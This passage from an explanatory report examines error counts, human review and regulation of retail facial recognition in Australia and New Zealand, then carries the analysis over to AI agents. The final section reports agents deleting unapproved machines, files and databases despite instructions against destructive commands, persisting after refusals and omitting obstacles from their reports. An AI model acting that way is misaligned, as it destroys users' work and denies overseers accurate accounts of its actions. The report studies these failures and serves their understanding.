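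Another checklist item was never resolved. The standards required Kmart to weigh the system against reasonable alternatives, but in five checklists between September 2021 and June 2022, Kmart noted that the previous loss-prevention team "did not hand over any assessments". It had scheduled an assessment for early to mid-2022, but Kind had no evidence that it took place. Meanwhile, Kmart extended the system to more stores. A deadline, with a rule to stop if Kmart missed it, might have forced someone to act.

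Customers had little chance of exposing a mistake. Kmart told employees in its staff guides that they should "under no circumstances" tell customers about the technology. The April 2022 guide still included this instruction, months after Kmart had started mentioning facial recognition on its entrance signs. The instruction also conflicted with the Wesfarmers standards, which required Kmart to confirm that it used the technology if a customer asked. A customer who was refused a refund might have complained about the refusal, but would not have known that there was an enrolment to challenge.

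### What a privacy ruling leaves out

The OAIC examined Bunnings and Kmart under the principles on consent, notice, privacy policies and, at Bunnings, internal procedures. Neither investigation covered APP 10, which requires organisations to take reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate. KWM's list of six issues on which Bunnings and the regulator disagreed before the tribunal does not include the accuracy of the software. The published Kmart decision does not give a count of false matches, an error rate or a threshold, although some of this may have been redacted.

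The FTC obtained much better figures on Rite Aid, probably partly because the law is different. The American unfairness test requires injury to consumers, so the FTC had to show that false matches were harming people. The Australian exception depends on whether the retailer reasonably believed it needed to collect the data, which puts the focus on crime, alternatives and the number of people scanned. Kind did mention the harm to people enrolled for something they had not done, but she could reach her conclusion without knowing how many such people there were.

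The outcomes of the two cases are therefore very weak evidence of how accurate either system was, or which made fewer mistakes. Bunnings won its main point because the tribunal accepted that it faced serious violence and theft by repeat offenders. Kmart lost because Kind thought a modest reduction in refund fraud could not justify scanning everybody.

The investigations revealed much more about how the retailers organised their checks. Kmart had to give the regulator its staff guides and compliance checklists, which show who could enrol people, what staff told customers and how long known gaps went unfixed. A single shopper's complaint would have been unlikely to uncover these documents.

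The form of the proceedings also affected what evidence became public. The sixteen false positives at Bunnings came out because a barrister questioned a witness about them, but Kind decided the Kmart case on written submissions, without a hearing. Kmart has asked the tribunal to review Kind's ruling, and the hearings due in early 2027 may produce similar evidence. They will also test how far the Bunnings decision extends, since Kmart can now argue that its belief only had to be reasonably open to it.

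Panichi points out that the tribunal in the Bunnings case did not decide what redress a person should have if a retailer wrongly adds them to its database, or what should happen if false positives unfairly affect certain ethnic groups. It also did not decide when one Bunnings store may share its database with another.

### The 2026 guidance

The OAIC has since updated its guidance for retailers. According to its announcement, the new version explains how the exceptions to consent apply in shops, and retailers must assess each proposed use on its own facts and take a "precautionary approach". The announcement does not mention an acceptable error rate or any test of the staff who review alerts. In its original guide of November 2024, the OAIC told organisations to consider accuracy and bias, and the announcement does not suggest that it has dropped that advice.

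The law firm KWM draws a stricter lesson from the tribunal's decision. It advises retailers to complete a privacy impact assessment before even a trial of facial recognition, and to have training and review mechanisms in place "from day one". This is advice to clients, but the tribunal's criticism of Bunnings supports it.

Bunnings is preparing to introduce facial recognition across its Australian stores in phases. It says it is first completing a privacy impact assessment, planning its training and oversight, and applying what it learned from using the technology in New Zealand. Its published safeguards do not include measuring false alerts or looking for people enrolled by mistake, though the assessment could cover both. Bunnings has promised updates before the launch but has not said whether they will include error figures.

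## What did a New Zealand supermarket trial find when errors were counted?

Foodstuffs North Island published an error count, which the Australian rulings lack. Its facial recognition system sent 1,742 alerts during the 2024 trial in New Zealand, and staff confirmed 1,208 of them as matches. Staff also approached at least nine people who had been misidentified.

The figures come from two reviews. The analytics firm Scarlatti designed and evaluated the trial, and its main results appear in Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use* (2024). New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner, Michael Webster, published an inquiry in June 2025. Neither reviewer was completely independent of the trial. Sagen, a critic of the technology, points out in *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial* that Foodstuffs paid Scarlatti and that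 the Commissioner's office had proposed the trial.

### How the trial worked

The seven-month trial covered 25 New World and PAK'nSAVE supermarkets. Other Foodstuffs stores, without facial recognition, reported their incidents for comparison.

Under the rules in Foodstuffs' September 2024 privacy assessment, staff could enrol people who had stolen, damaged property, attacked or threatened someone, or returned despite a trespass notice (a formal ban from the store). They could also enrol accomplices, such as a getaway driver. Two authorised employees had to agree that the person qualified and that the entry was accurate. Staff could not enrol anyone under 18 or anyone with a disability. Offenders stayed on the store's list for up to two years and accomplices for three months.

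The software sent an alert when it scored a match at 90% or higher. Two trained employees then had to judge the faces "reasonably identical" before anyone acted. Afterwards, one of them recorded the outcome and a second verified the entry.

### How many alerts were right

Of the 1,742 alerts, 1,208 were confirmed matches, an alert precision of 69%. That is close to the 64% in the earlier example of a shop with 1,000 enrolments.

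The true precision could be higher or lower. Staff may have left some of the other 534 alerts unconfirmed because the visitor had already gone or the picture was too poor to judge, and some of those visitors may have been on the list. But a confirmed match means only that employees thought two pictures showed the same person. If they were wrong about one confirmed match in twenty, precision was 66%.

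Foodstuffs' general counsel, Julian Benefield, cited the 1,742 alerts and said "we've gotten it right over 98% of the time". That figure makes sense as the share of approaches that were correct. Staff approached someone after about half of the alerts, or about 870 times, and nine wrong approaches are about 1% of that. For the software itself to have been right over 98% of the time, nearly all of the 534 unconfirmed alerts would have to have been correct.

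If those 534 were all false matches, staff caught 98% of the mistakes, rejecting 534 and letting nine through. But the nine include only the mistakes that came to light, so the real rate was probably lower. Careful checking was easier because the average store received only 70 alerts in seven months, or one every three days. Two employees can compare pictures properly at that pace, but they would struggle with the 40 false alerts a day in the earlier example of a shared watchlist.

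The Office of the Privacy Commissioner also reports that the system scanned 225,972,004 faces, including repeat scans of the same person. That is about 42,000 scans per store per day, far more than the likely number of shoppers. Dividing false alerts by scans would therefore greatly understate a visitor's chance of triggering one.

### Why the number of errors kept rising

When the trial ended, Foodstuffs North Island reported one misidentification and four cases in which staff established a customer's identity after speaking to them. By December 2024, Scarlatti had identified nine cases in which staff wrongly approached a customer. The Commissioner then estimated, in a report Sagen quotes, that the verification process had failed up to 13 times. That count includes people whom staff approached without the required two checks, so some of them may have been real offenders.

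Sagen also points to 104 cases with unclear records. In 70 of them, the store's notes did not make clear whether the person was a match or whether staff had approached them. The same was true of three others. In the remaining 31, staff had approached someone but not recorded whether the match was right.

| What counts as an error | Cases | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Misidentifications Foodstuffs announced in September 2024 | 5 | 0.3% |
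| Wrong approaches in Scarlatti's evaluation | 9 | 0.5% |
| The Commissioner's upper estimate of failed verification | 13 | 0.7% |
| The same 13 plus every unclear record | 117 | 6.7% |

Sagen is right that poor records leave the true number uncertain, but she calls all 117 cases failures. Most of the unclear ones were probably ordinary alerts with careless notes.

Even nine errors in 870 approaches is a high rate, about one in 97, compared with the one in 500 assumed in the earlier Facewatch example. At the Foodstuffs rate, the 25,000 monthly approaches in that example would include about 260 innocent people rather than 50.

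None of these counts includes mistaken enrolments or false matches that staff confirmed without noticing the error. The system deleted the new pictures by midnight, which protected shoppers' privacy but also destroyed the best evidence of mistakes, so an auditor could not easily recheck the matches later.

### The Rotorua case

On 2 April 2024, Te Ani Solomon was at the New World Westend supermarket in Rotorua with her teenage son when staff told her she was banned for shoplifting. Solomon, who is Māori, says they were looking at a phone picture of a different Māori woman, who was wearing a cap (Waatea News, *Facial recognition fails tech and ethics tests*, 2024). She told RNZ (2024) that she had stood in front of her son "embarrassed, trying to justify how I wasn't a thief".

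Two of the trial's safeguards should have prevented this. Staff should have checked that the enrolled picture was good enough to use, and two employees should have compared it with Solomon's face before anyone spoke to her. Sagen reports that the inquiry traced one serious misidentification, possibly Solomon's, to four factors, including Foodstuffs' failure to check its watchlists for low-quality images before the trial began.

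Conchie (2024) reports in *Supermarket facial recognition trial* that the store called the incident a "genuine case of human error". But Foodstuffs' response to such cases suggests that the software was also at fault. It raised the threshold from 90% to 92.5% after false positives had harmed two people, according to MinterEllisonRuddWatts' *Privacy Commissioner releases findings on facial recognition technology trial* (2025). That change makes sense only as a remedy for false matches. If Solomon was one of the two, the software probably mistook her for the woman in the cap, and staff failed to notice.

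Foodstuffs says it also gave staff more training and changed how they verify matches. The date of the threshold change is less clear. MinterEllisonRuddWatts places it during the trial, but Foodstuffs still gave the threshold as 90% in its September 2024 assessment.

The trial already included two-person checks and careful records when staff stopped Solomon, but these did not protect her. Foodstuffs did, however, know about the mistakes soon enough to change its procedures. The trial therefore shows that a retailer can count many of its errors and correct their causes, even if it cannot prevent them all.

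### Did the system reduce violence?

Scarlatti estimated that facial recognition reduced serious harm in the trial stores by 16%, or about 100 events, which is about four per store. This implies that the stores would have had about 625 events without it. The events included verbal abuse and disorderly conduct as well as assaults. Scarlatti's director, Adam Barker, attributed about half of the reduction to staff intervening and the rest to offenders staying away.

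The estimate is uncertain, and Foodstuffs' summary gives no margin of error. The company's early figure was 130 events, and it now cites about 115. According to Sagen, the comparison stores became less diligent about reporting incidents, so the evaluators had to switch to comparing how outcomes changed over time. The stores were also not randomly assigned to the two groups.

Crime in the wider group was also changing quickly. Foodstuffs reported a 42% fall in serious incidents in one quarter, apparently across its roughly 320 stores. The 25 trial stores could hardly have caused that, and swings that large make a 16% effect hard to isolate. Some benefit is still plausible, because Foodstuffs says the trial stores became about 40% better than the comparison stores at recognising people with trespass notices.

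Solomon objected that nine wrongly approached shoppers were too many for 100 prevented events, about one innocent person for every eleven events. Barker thought the benefits outweighed this risk and cited a survey in which 79% of adults accepted facial recognition in shops even if it reduced harm by less than 1%. But Sagen quotes the evaluators' judgement that the technology most likely made false approaches more common, because staff approached more people.

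The effect may have weakened since the trial. In its *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026), Foodstuffs North Island estimates that the system had prevented 369 serious incidents by early July 2026, a reduction of 13% since the trial began. Subtracting the trial's 115 leaves about 254 over the next 22 months, or about 12 a month, compared with 16 during the trial. Offenders may have grown used to the cameras, though other changes in crime could explain the drop. Foodstuffs gives no updated count of wrong approaches alongside these benefits.

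### The Commissioner's conditions

Webster concluded that the trial complied with the Privacy Act because its safeguards reduced a high level of intrusion to an acceptable level. His office told other retailers that this was "not a green light", Warner reports in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. Simpson Grierson explains that before permanent use or expansion, Foodstuffs had to review whether a 92.5% threshold was high enough and keep its watchlists focused on seriously harmful behaviour, not ordinary shoplifting. MinterEllisonRuddWatts adds that the Commissioner recommended independent evaluation of any future use and expected regular audits.

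Unlike the Australian investigations, this inquiry also considered the legal duty to keep personal information accurate. Sagen argues that Foodstuffs breached that duty. Her best evidence is the Commissioner's statement that the company should have checked for low-quality images before starting, though he found that the trial complied.

The Commissioner was less confident about how the system treats Māori and Pacific people. The software's Australian developer, Vix Vizion, had not trained it on a New Zealand population. Training on similar groups in Australia reduced the risk of bias, according to Simpson Grierson, but the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025) says "we can't be completely confident" that the technology has dealt with this risk. The Commissioner therefore required human checks, although these had failed Solomon. He also expected Foodstuffs to monitor how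 skin tone affects the software's accuracy and the staff's response, according to RNZ's *Privacy commissioner inquiry finds supermarket facial recognition tech's use is justified* (2025).

The trial could not show whether Māori shoppers faced more errors. Sagen says the stores did not record the ethnicity of the people they misidentified, and nine cases would have been too few anyway. If a fifth of shoppers were Māori and everyone faced the same risk, four or more of the nine would still be Māori about 9% of the time by chance. The 534 unconfirmed alerts would have been a better sample for testing the software, but someone would have had to study the pictures before the system deleted them.

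Being barred from a supermarket is also serious in New Zealand, where 95% of people shop at one of the two main grocery groups each week. The Māori data ethicist Karaitiana Taiuru told Waatea News that Foodstuffs had been irresponsible to run the trial at all, especially in areas with many Māori and Pacific residents.

Facial recognition in shops now also falls under the Biometric Processing Privacy Code 2025. According to MinterEllisonRuddWatts' summary of the draft, organisations must justify their purpose, tell people what they collect, keep as little as possible and secure it. Simpson Grierson adds that they must consider whether the effect on privacy is proportionate. None of these duties explicitly requires measuring errors, but a retailer can hardly judge whether its system is proportionate without knowing how many innocent people its staff confront.

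### What happened after the trial

The 25 stores kept using facial recognition when the trial ended, and in August 2026 Foodstuffs said they intended to continue. The threshold is now 93%. Staff may enrol someone for theft only if the goods were of high value, and must check that the picture is good enough. People whom staff misidentify can choose a resolution process based on tikanga (Māori custom).

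Head office now receives an automatic email about every alert, so it can spot patterns that a single store would miss. But the email leaves out the new picture, so head office cannot use it to check whether a match was right. Foodstuffs also reviews enrolments every quarter and removes those with poor images or "excessive false positives". A poor image could still cause false matches for up to three months before the next review.

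Other retailers have followed, and both of the country's big supermarket groups now use facial recognition on their customers. In October 2025, Foodstuffs South Island, a separate company, began a three-month trial in three Christchurch stores, according to Biometric Update's *Foodstuffs’ expands NZ facial recognition trial, targets retail crime*. Bunnings was using the technology in 32 North Island stores by June 2026, according to Local Matters' *Facial recognition rollout reaches Mangawhai* (2026). In December, Woolworths confirmed a trial in two Auckland supermarkets, citing a 360% rise in weapons incidents over four years, as News Wire's *Woolworths trials facial recognition in Auckland supermarkets* (2026) reports.

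## How many false matches can a human reviewer catch?

An untrained person comparing two good photographs can catch most of the false matches that facial recognition software makes. In a large recent experiment, reviewers wrongly accepted 8.5% of false matches at the loosest threshold tested and 21% at the strictest. Shop staff will probably do worse, because their pictures are poorer and they already know the software has reported a match.

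Retailers rely heavily on human reviewers to catch false matches. Sainsbury's says a trained manager reviews every match, Bunnings' former security chief testified that staff double-checked every alert, and Foodstuffs required two employees to agree. None of them appears to have published a test of how well its staff compare faces.

### 801 people and twelve pairs of faces

*Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of 801 volunteers with no training in face comparison. The researchers ran passport-style photographs of about 2,100 people through four commercial algorithms and calculated the thresholds at which each algorithm would produce false match rates of one in 1,000, one in 10,000, one in 100,000 and one in a million.

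These four thresholds defined three bands of similarity. From each band, the researchers took the three pairs of different people that the algorithm scored as most alike, excluding twins. They then added three pairs that showed the same person, chosen for their unusually low scores.

Each volunteer saw the twelve pairs from one algorithm, in random order and with no time limit. They rated each pair on a seven-point scale, from absolutely certain the people were different to absolutely certain they were the same person. The researchers counted "not sure" as "different".

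| False match rate at the band's two thresholds | False matches accepted | False matches caught | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 91.5% | 1.81 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | about 10% | about 90% | 1.70 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 21% | 79% | 1.24 |

The middle row's percentages are calculated from the published sensitivity figures. Edakoth and colleagues write in their discussion that detection rates "dropped by more than half" at the strictest level, but their results show a drop from 91.5% to 79%, or about a seventh. The share of false matches that reviewers missed more than doubled. A retailer that believed the mistaken sentence might abandon a check that still caught about four in five false matches.

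Reviewers were worse at recognising true matches, accepting only 67% of them. These were difficult examples, so staff should do better with typical ones. But wrongly rejecting many true matches would also make a retailer's records inaccurate. Suppose a chain receives 1,000 alerts, of which 640 are correct, and its staff perform like the volunteers at the strictest level. They would confirm about 429 correct alerts and 76 false ones. Head office would conclude from their forms that alert precision was about 50%, when it was 64%. It also couldn't tell which 76 confirmed matches were wrong.

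### What the sensitivity figure means

A reviewer could catch every false match by always answering "different", but would then never recognise a shoplifter. Sensitivity (d′, or "d prime") accounts for both kinds of error. It treats the reviewer as scoring how alike the two faces in each pair look. True matches score higher on average than false ones, but the two sets of scores overlap. Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, which describe how spread out the scores are, so a d′ of zero means the reviewer is guessing.

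d′ = z(share of true matches accepted) − z(share of false matches accepted)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. The 67% of true matches becomes 0.44 and the 8.5% of false matches becomes −1.37, so d′ is 0.44 + 1.37 = 1.81. At the strictest level, the 21% becomes −0.80, so d′ falls to 1.24.

Suppose a reviewer sees one true match and one false match and has to pick the true one. A reviewer with a d′ of 1.81 would be right about 90% of the time, and one with a d′ of 1.24 about 81%. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

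Edakoth and colleagues also report that reviewers were less likely to answer "different" for pairs in the strictest band, probably because the faces in that band looked more alike. The reviewers' attitude probably didn't change, since they saw the pairs in random order and weren't told which band each pair came from.

### A strict threshold leaves the hardest errors

When a retailer raises the threshold, the software stops reporting visitors who only vaguely resemble someone on the watchlist. The remaining false matches are between people with very similar faces, and these are also the ones a human reviewer is most likely to get wrong. Poor photographs cannot explain the result, because all the pictures in the experiment were high quality.

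A stricter threshold would still leave far fewer innocent shoppers at risk of accusation, even though staff would catch a smaller share of the errors. At a false match rate of one in 10,000, the earlier shop with 2,000 visitors a day and 1,000 enrolments would get about 200 false alerts a day, and staff who performed like the volunteers would accept about 23 of them. At one in 100,000, it would get 20 false alerts a day and staff would accept about four.

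The choice of algorithm also mattered, even though all four had comparable accuracy. In the strictest band, the published sensitivity figures imply that reviewers accepted about 17% of the false matches from two of the algorithms, 24% from another and 29% from the fourth. Two equally accurate products could therefore lead a retailer to make quite different numbers of wrong accusations. Vendors' accuracy figures would not reveal this, since they measure the software alone. But each algorithm supplied only three pairs per band, so a few unusual lookalikes could account for much of the gap.

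The experiment did not cover the strictest settings in use. The National Physical Laboratory's results for Corsight implied a false match rate of roughly one in 100 million at threshold 55, a hundred times stricter than the top of the experiment's strictest band. Edakoth and colleagues had too few photographs to find false matches that convincing. They expect people to do even worse on such matches, which is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

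### Would shop staff do better or worse?

The volunteers compared evenly lit, front-facing photographs. A guard may have a blurred still of someone in a cap, which would probably make mistakes more common. But a guard can also look at the visitor's height, build or tattoos, any of which might rule out a match.

The volunteers could also take as long as they liked, while a guard may have only seconds before the visitor disappears down an aisle. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. Participants were least accurate when they had two seconds.

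Nine of the twelve pairs in the main experiment showed different people, so volunteers may have got used to answering "different". In a shop where nearly all alerts are correct, staff would get used to confirming them. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) describes an older experiment in which people missed about a quarter of mismatched pairs when these made up half the test, and nearly half of them when they made up only 10%. A very accurate system could therefore make staff less alert to its rare errors.

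More recent evidence is less clear. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) varied the share of mismatched pairs from 50% down to 5% and found no significant effect on overall accuracy. But the 5% condition contained only two mismatched pairs, too few to rule out an effect. Low precision might even make staff more sceptical of alerts. This could have happened at Bunnings during the two months when there were sixteen false alerts and apparently no correct ones.

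The researchers chose the most similar pairs in each band, while a shop's false matches would include easier ones. This probably made the volunteers look worse than they would be in practice. But poor pictures, haste and the expectation of a match all make false matches harder to catch, so a retailer should not assume that its staff will catch 79% of them.

### When the reviewer knows what the software decided

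Edakoth and colleagues did not tell volunteers what the algorithm had decided, but a guard always knows, because the software sends an alert only when it finds a match.

An older experiment, *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020), suggests how much this matters. Volunteers compared pairs of faces, some with labels saying that a computer or another person had already judged them. Each pair was labelled "same person" for some volunteers and "different people" for others. Volunteers wrongly accepted 19% of the mismatched pairs when there was no label, 25% when the label said "same person" and 17% when it said "different people". Adding the six-point increase from the "same person" label to the newer study's 21% would give 27%, although the two studies used different faces.

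The labels changed how much resemblance people required before answering "same", but did not measurably reduce their ability to tell faces apart. An employee may therefore examine both pictures carefully and still be too ready to agree with the software.

In Hua and colleagues' test, participants first answered alone and then saw the verdict of a simulated system that was right 92.3% of the time. Seeing the verdict raised their average accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%. But when the system was wrong, participants who had answered correctly often switched to its verdict. They did so 33% of the time if they had been guessing and 7% of the time if they had felt certain.

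The system alone would have scored higher than the people using it, because they also overruled some of its correct verdicts. This does not mean a shop should drop human review. Shop staff see only the alerts, so at this stage they can let a false match stand or let a real offender go, but they cannot create a false match for a visitor the software ignored.

#### Scores and warnings

Some alerts, including Facewatch's, come with a percentage score. When Kokje and colleagues added similarity scores to the software's verdicts, the scores did not help people catch the software's errors, and overall accuracy rose by only about 1%. Participants' accuracy was 29% lower when the verdict was wrong than when it was right.

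Mueller and colleagues found in 2024 that showing people a score had a modest advantage over showing them only a "match" or "mismatch" verdict. People shown only the verdict leaned towards answering "match" and were overconfident about difficult pairs, but they were no less accurate. Rite Aid's alerts generally lacked scores, but adding them would probably not have helped reviewers catch many more false matches on its own.

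In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) showed 149 people a picture of a suspect and three lookalikes who were presumably innocent. In one task, they randomly assigned confidence scores to the lookalikes. Participants thought the lookalike with the highest score most resembled the suspect, but they identified that person as the culprit no more often than the other two. Information about a person's past may do more harm than confidence scores.

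In another task, the researchers replaced the scores with short biographical notes, also assigned at random. Participants most often misidentified the person whose note mentioned convictions for similar crimes. A shop alert that names an alleged offence could have a similar effect, although staff may need to know whether the enrolled person has been violent.

#### Deciding before seeing the verdict

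One possible remedy is to have the reviewer judge the faces before seeing the software's verdict. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 86 people. Participants answered first and saw the software's verdict only if it differed from their answer.

This reduced how often people followed wrong advice they had been shown, from 2.1% of all decisions to 0.9%. But in about 26% of the cases where the software was wrong, participants had already made the same mistake. The software's verdict then matched theirs, so nothing prompted a second look. Counting those cases, final answers matched the software's errors in 2.8% of all decisions, more than when participants saw every verdict from the start.

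Having reviewers compare the faces before they see the software's result reduces the pressure to agree with it, but does not help when two people look so alike that the reviewer makes the same mistake as the software. It would also be awkward to arrange in a shop, because the alert shows that the software has found a match. The retailer would need to send a reviewer unlabelled pairs of faces, including some that the software had not matched.

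### What training adds

Routine experience of checking faces seems to do little to improve accuracy. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, gave people a passport photograph and eight lookalikes chosen by an algorithm, and asked whether any of the eight showed the same person. Passport officers with an average of eight years' service did no better than untrained participants. Seven specialist facial examiners, who had much more training and compared faces in detail, beat both groups by 20 percentage points.

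The software in that study is now old, but its comparison between groups of people is still useful. It suggests that good examiners exist, though the sample was only seven people and the study cannot show whether their skill came from training or natural ability. Shops are unlikely to have such a specialist at every entrance. Mueller and colleagues cite earlier research in which supermarket cashiers matched faces no better than untrained people.

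Short courses help much less. *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* (Carragher and Hancock, 2026) reports that courses lasting hours or days improve performance by about 6% or not at all. Rite Aid planned one to two hours of training, mostly on using the app, which probably would not have made employees good reviewers even if everyone had attended.

People's ability to match faces varies widely, from exceptional to close to guessing. A retailer might gain more by giving the job to its best face matchers than by sending everyone on the same course. Identifying them would also show managers which employees should not confirm matches at all.

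### Does a second reviewer solve the problem?

Suppose staff may act on a match only if two reviewers accept it, and each reviewer accepts 21% of false matches. If their errors were independent, both would accept about 4% of false matches (0.21 × 0.21). The second reviewer would catch 79% of the false matches the first accepted.

The same rule would also discard many correct alerts. If each reviewer recognised 67% of true matches, only 45% would pass both. A shop might accept that loss to protect innocent customers, but a manager worried about a violent offender might object. The loss should be smaller with typical true matches, which are easier to recognise than those in the experiment.

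Two reviewers' errors are unlikely to be independent, because some lookalikes fool nearly everyone. For example, if half of the false matches are easy and each reviewer accepts 2% of them, while the other half are hard and each accepts 40%, then each reviewer accepts 21% overall. If their errors are independent within each group, both reviewers accept 16% of the hard pairs and almost none of the easy ones. About 8% of all false matches then get through, nearly twice the 4.4% expected if their errors were independent across all pairs.

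More generally, if p is the chance that a reviewer accepts a particular false match,

share accepted by both = (average of p)² + variance of p

The variance measures how much p differs between pairs of faces. If every pair were equally likely to fool a reviewer, the variance would be zero and two reviewers would both miss 4% of false matches. If 21% of pairs fooled everybody and the rest fooled nobody, the second reviewer would catch nothing the first had missed, and the figure would stay at 21%.

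The true figure for two reviewers is probably between these extremes. Carragher and Hancock had 113 people take the same face-matching test three times. Averaging one person's repeated answers improved accuracy, but combining answers from different people improved it more, so people make partly different mistakes. Howard and colleagues cite an earlier study in which pairs of people did worse than they would have if their errors were independent.

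The gain from a second reviewer also depends on the two judging separately. In Howard and colleagues' experiment, a label influenced people just as much when it supposedly came from another person as when it supposedly came from a computer. If a guard asks a colleague "that's him, isn't it?", the colleague's judgement is no longer independent. Foodstuffs required two employees to compare faces, yet staff still wrongly approached at least nine people. The published counts do not show how many of these mistakes happened because both reviewers were fooled.

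### The EU's two-person rule

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act requires a two-person check for some systems. A deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it, according to the text reproduced in *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025).

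The rule covers remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by comparing them with a database. A shop's watchlist system appears to fit this description, but a passport gate that only checks whether travellers are who they claim to be does not. EU or national lawmakers can exempt police, migration, border control and asylum authorities from the two-person check if they consider it disproportionate, but the exemption does not cover retailers.

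No shop has to comply yet. The rule was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the duties for this category of high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The rule does not cover the British, American, Australian and New Zealand stores in the earlier cases. It also does not make a watchlist lawful, since a European retailer must also comply with data protection law.

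The word "separately" in Article 14(5) should prevent a colleague from simply agreeing after hearing the first reviewer's answer. A shop with one employee on the night shift would need a second reviewer elsewhere or would have to ignore its alerts. But the article sets no maximum error rate, so two reviewers could follow the procedure correctly and still accept many of the same false matches.

Article 14 also says that the people overseeing a system must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that providers should have to check whether their warnings create this awareness, but notes that it would be hard to prove a reviewer lacked it. Awareness may not be enough. Kokje and colleagues describe an older experiment in which participants followed an algorithm's labels even after being told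 to ignore them.

### An innocent person whose face matches

A reviewer cannot tell by comparing faces, however skilfully, that someone was added to the watchlist by mistake. When Byron Long returned to B&M in Cardiff, the shop's pictures did show him, so even two expert examiners working separately would have confirmed the match.

Better reviewers could even increase the number of accusations against people whom a chain enrolled by mistake. Suppose 30 alerts correctly match such people. Staff who recognise only 67% of true matches would confirm about 20 and leave the other ten people alone, while perfect reviewers would confirm all 30.

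## Which of these failures carry over to AI agents?

An AI agent can wrong an innocent customer in the same three ways as a shop's facial recognition system. It can misjudge a correctly identified person, rely on a false record, or act on the wrong account. The organisation that deploys it can also overlook these errors for the same reasons Rite Aid did. Agents also create some problems that the shops did not have. OpenAI has found in its own tests that agents sometimes keep trying after a refusal and sometimes leave obstacles out of their reports.

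### An agent that can freeze accounts

Suppose an online retailer uses an agent to review refund claims. The agent reads the customer's message and looks up the order, the courier's records and any earlier claims. It then pays the refund, refuses it or asks for more information. If a claim looks fraudulent, the agent can freeze the customer's account, which blocks new orders and the use of any store credit.

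| Error in a shop | Equivalent for the refund agent | Example | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False match | Wrong judgement | A customer reports three missing parcels in a year. A thief has been taking them from her lobby, but the agent treats the pattern as fraud. | Asking the courier about other losses at the address |
| Mistaken enrolment | Bad input record | A courier leaves a parcel next door and records it as delivered, so the agent treats an honest claim as a lie. | The courier's photograph of the doorstep |
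| Approach to the wrong person | Action on the wrong account | The agent finds real fraud by one Maria Jones and freezes the account of another. | Comparing the account number in the finding with the one frozen |

The first row fits least well, because two pictures either show the same person or they don't, but fraud depends on what the customer knew and intended. Two experienced investigators could disagree about the woman with the missing parcels. The retailer may therefore never know exactly how many judgements were wrong, though it can count the freezes it later reverses. Kmart's staff faced the same uncertainty about intent at the returns counter.

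An agent could also produce the bad records itself. If it writes "suspected refund fraud" on the woman's account, the note becomes evidence against her the next time she makes a claim. If the retailer uses a second agent to answer complaints, that agent may read the same note and courier record and reach the same conclusion. Facewatch's moderators had a similar problem when they watched the same clip as the shop.

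When offenders are rare, even an accurate system can flag more innocent people than guilty ones, and this is equally true of AI agents. Suppose the retailer receives 10,000 claims a month from different customers, and 100 are fraudulent. If the agent catches 90 of the fraudsters and wrongly freezes the accounts of 1% of the honest claimants, it freezes 99 honest customers' accounts. It has handled 98.9% of claims correctly, but 99 of the 189 frozen accounts belong to innocent people.

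### Losses that users have reported

The closest documented parallel to the two Maria Joneses comes from inside OpenAI. A user approved the deletion of three named virtual machines (simulated computers running on a larger one), but GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI released in mid-2026, could not find them. Without asking, it picked three others that the user had not approved, stopped the programs running on them and force-deleted coding workspaces, according to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*. The deletion may have destroyed work that nobody had saved elsewhere.

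The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) records that several developers said the model had deleted files and entire databases without authorisation. These reports cannot be used to calculate an error rate, for the same reason that Big Brother Watch's list of wrongly accused shoppers cannot.

At the software company PocketOS, an agent deleted a database volume, a unit of storage, while trying to fix a mismatch in login credentials. In a reply quoted by The Blaze, the agent said it had guessed the deletion would affect only a test environment, had not checked, and had broken an instruction against destructive commands. This admission is plausible but weak evidence, because the agent generated it afterwards, when someone asked why it had deleted the volume. A log of the commands it ran would be much better evidence.

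In all these cases, the people who lost data had chosen to run an agent and knew it had caused the loss. The refund customer is in a weaker position, more like a Rite Aid shopper's. She sees only that her account no longer works, and she may never learn that an agent froze it. So harm to people like her is probably less visible than harm to software developers, who can read the logs and complain in public.

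### One agent, many error rates

A facial recognition system has one main output, so a retailer can at least ask for its false match rate. The refund agent issues or refuses refunds, writes to customers and freezes accounts, and it may be good at one of these tasks and bad at another.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, shows how widely the rates can differ. OpenAI put several models into simulated workplaces with email, web browsers and sales software, and counted the tasks that ended in an unintended outcome. The instructions were ambiguous and many files and accounts looked alike, but every task could be completed safely. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a *confirmation policy*, instructions telling the agent when to pause for the user's approval, such as before a purchase.

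| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
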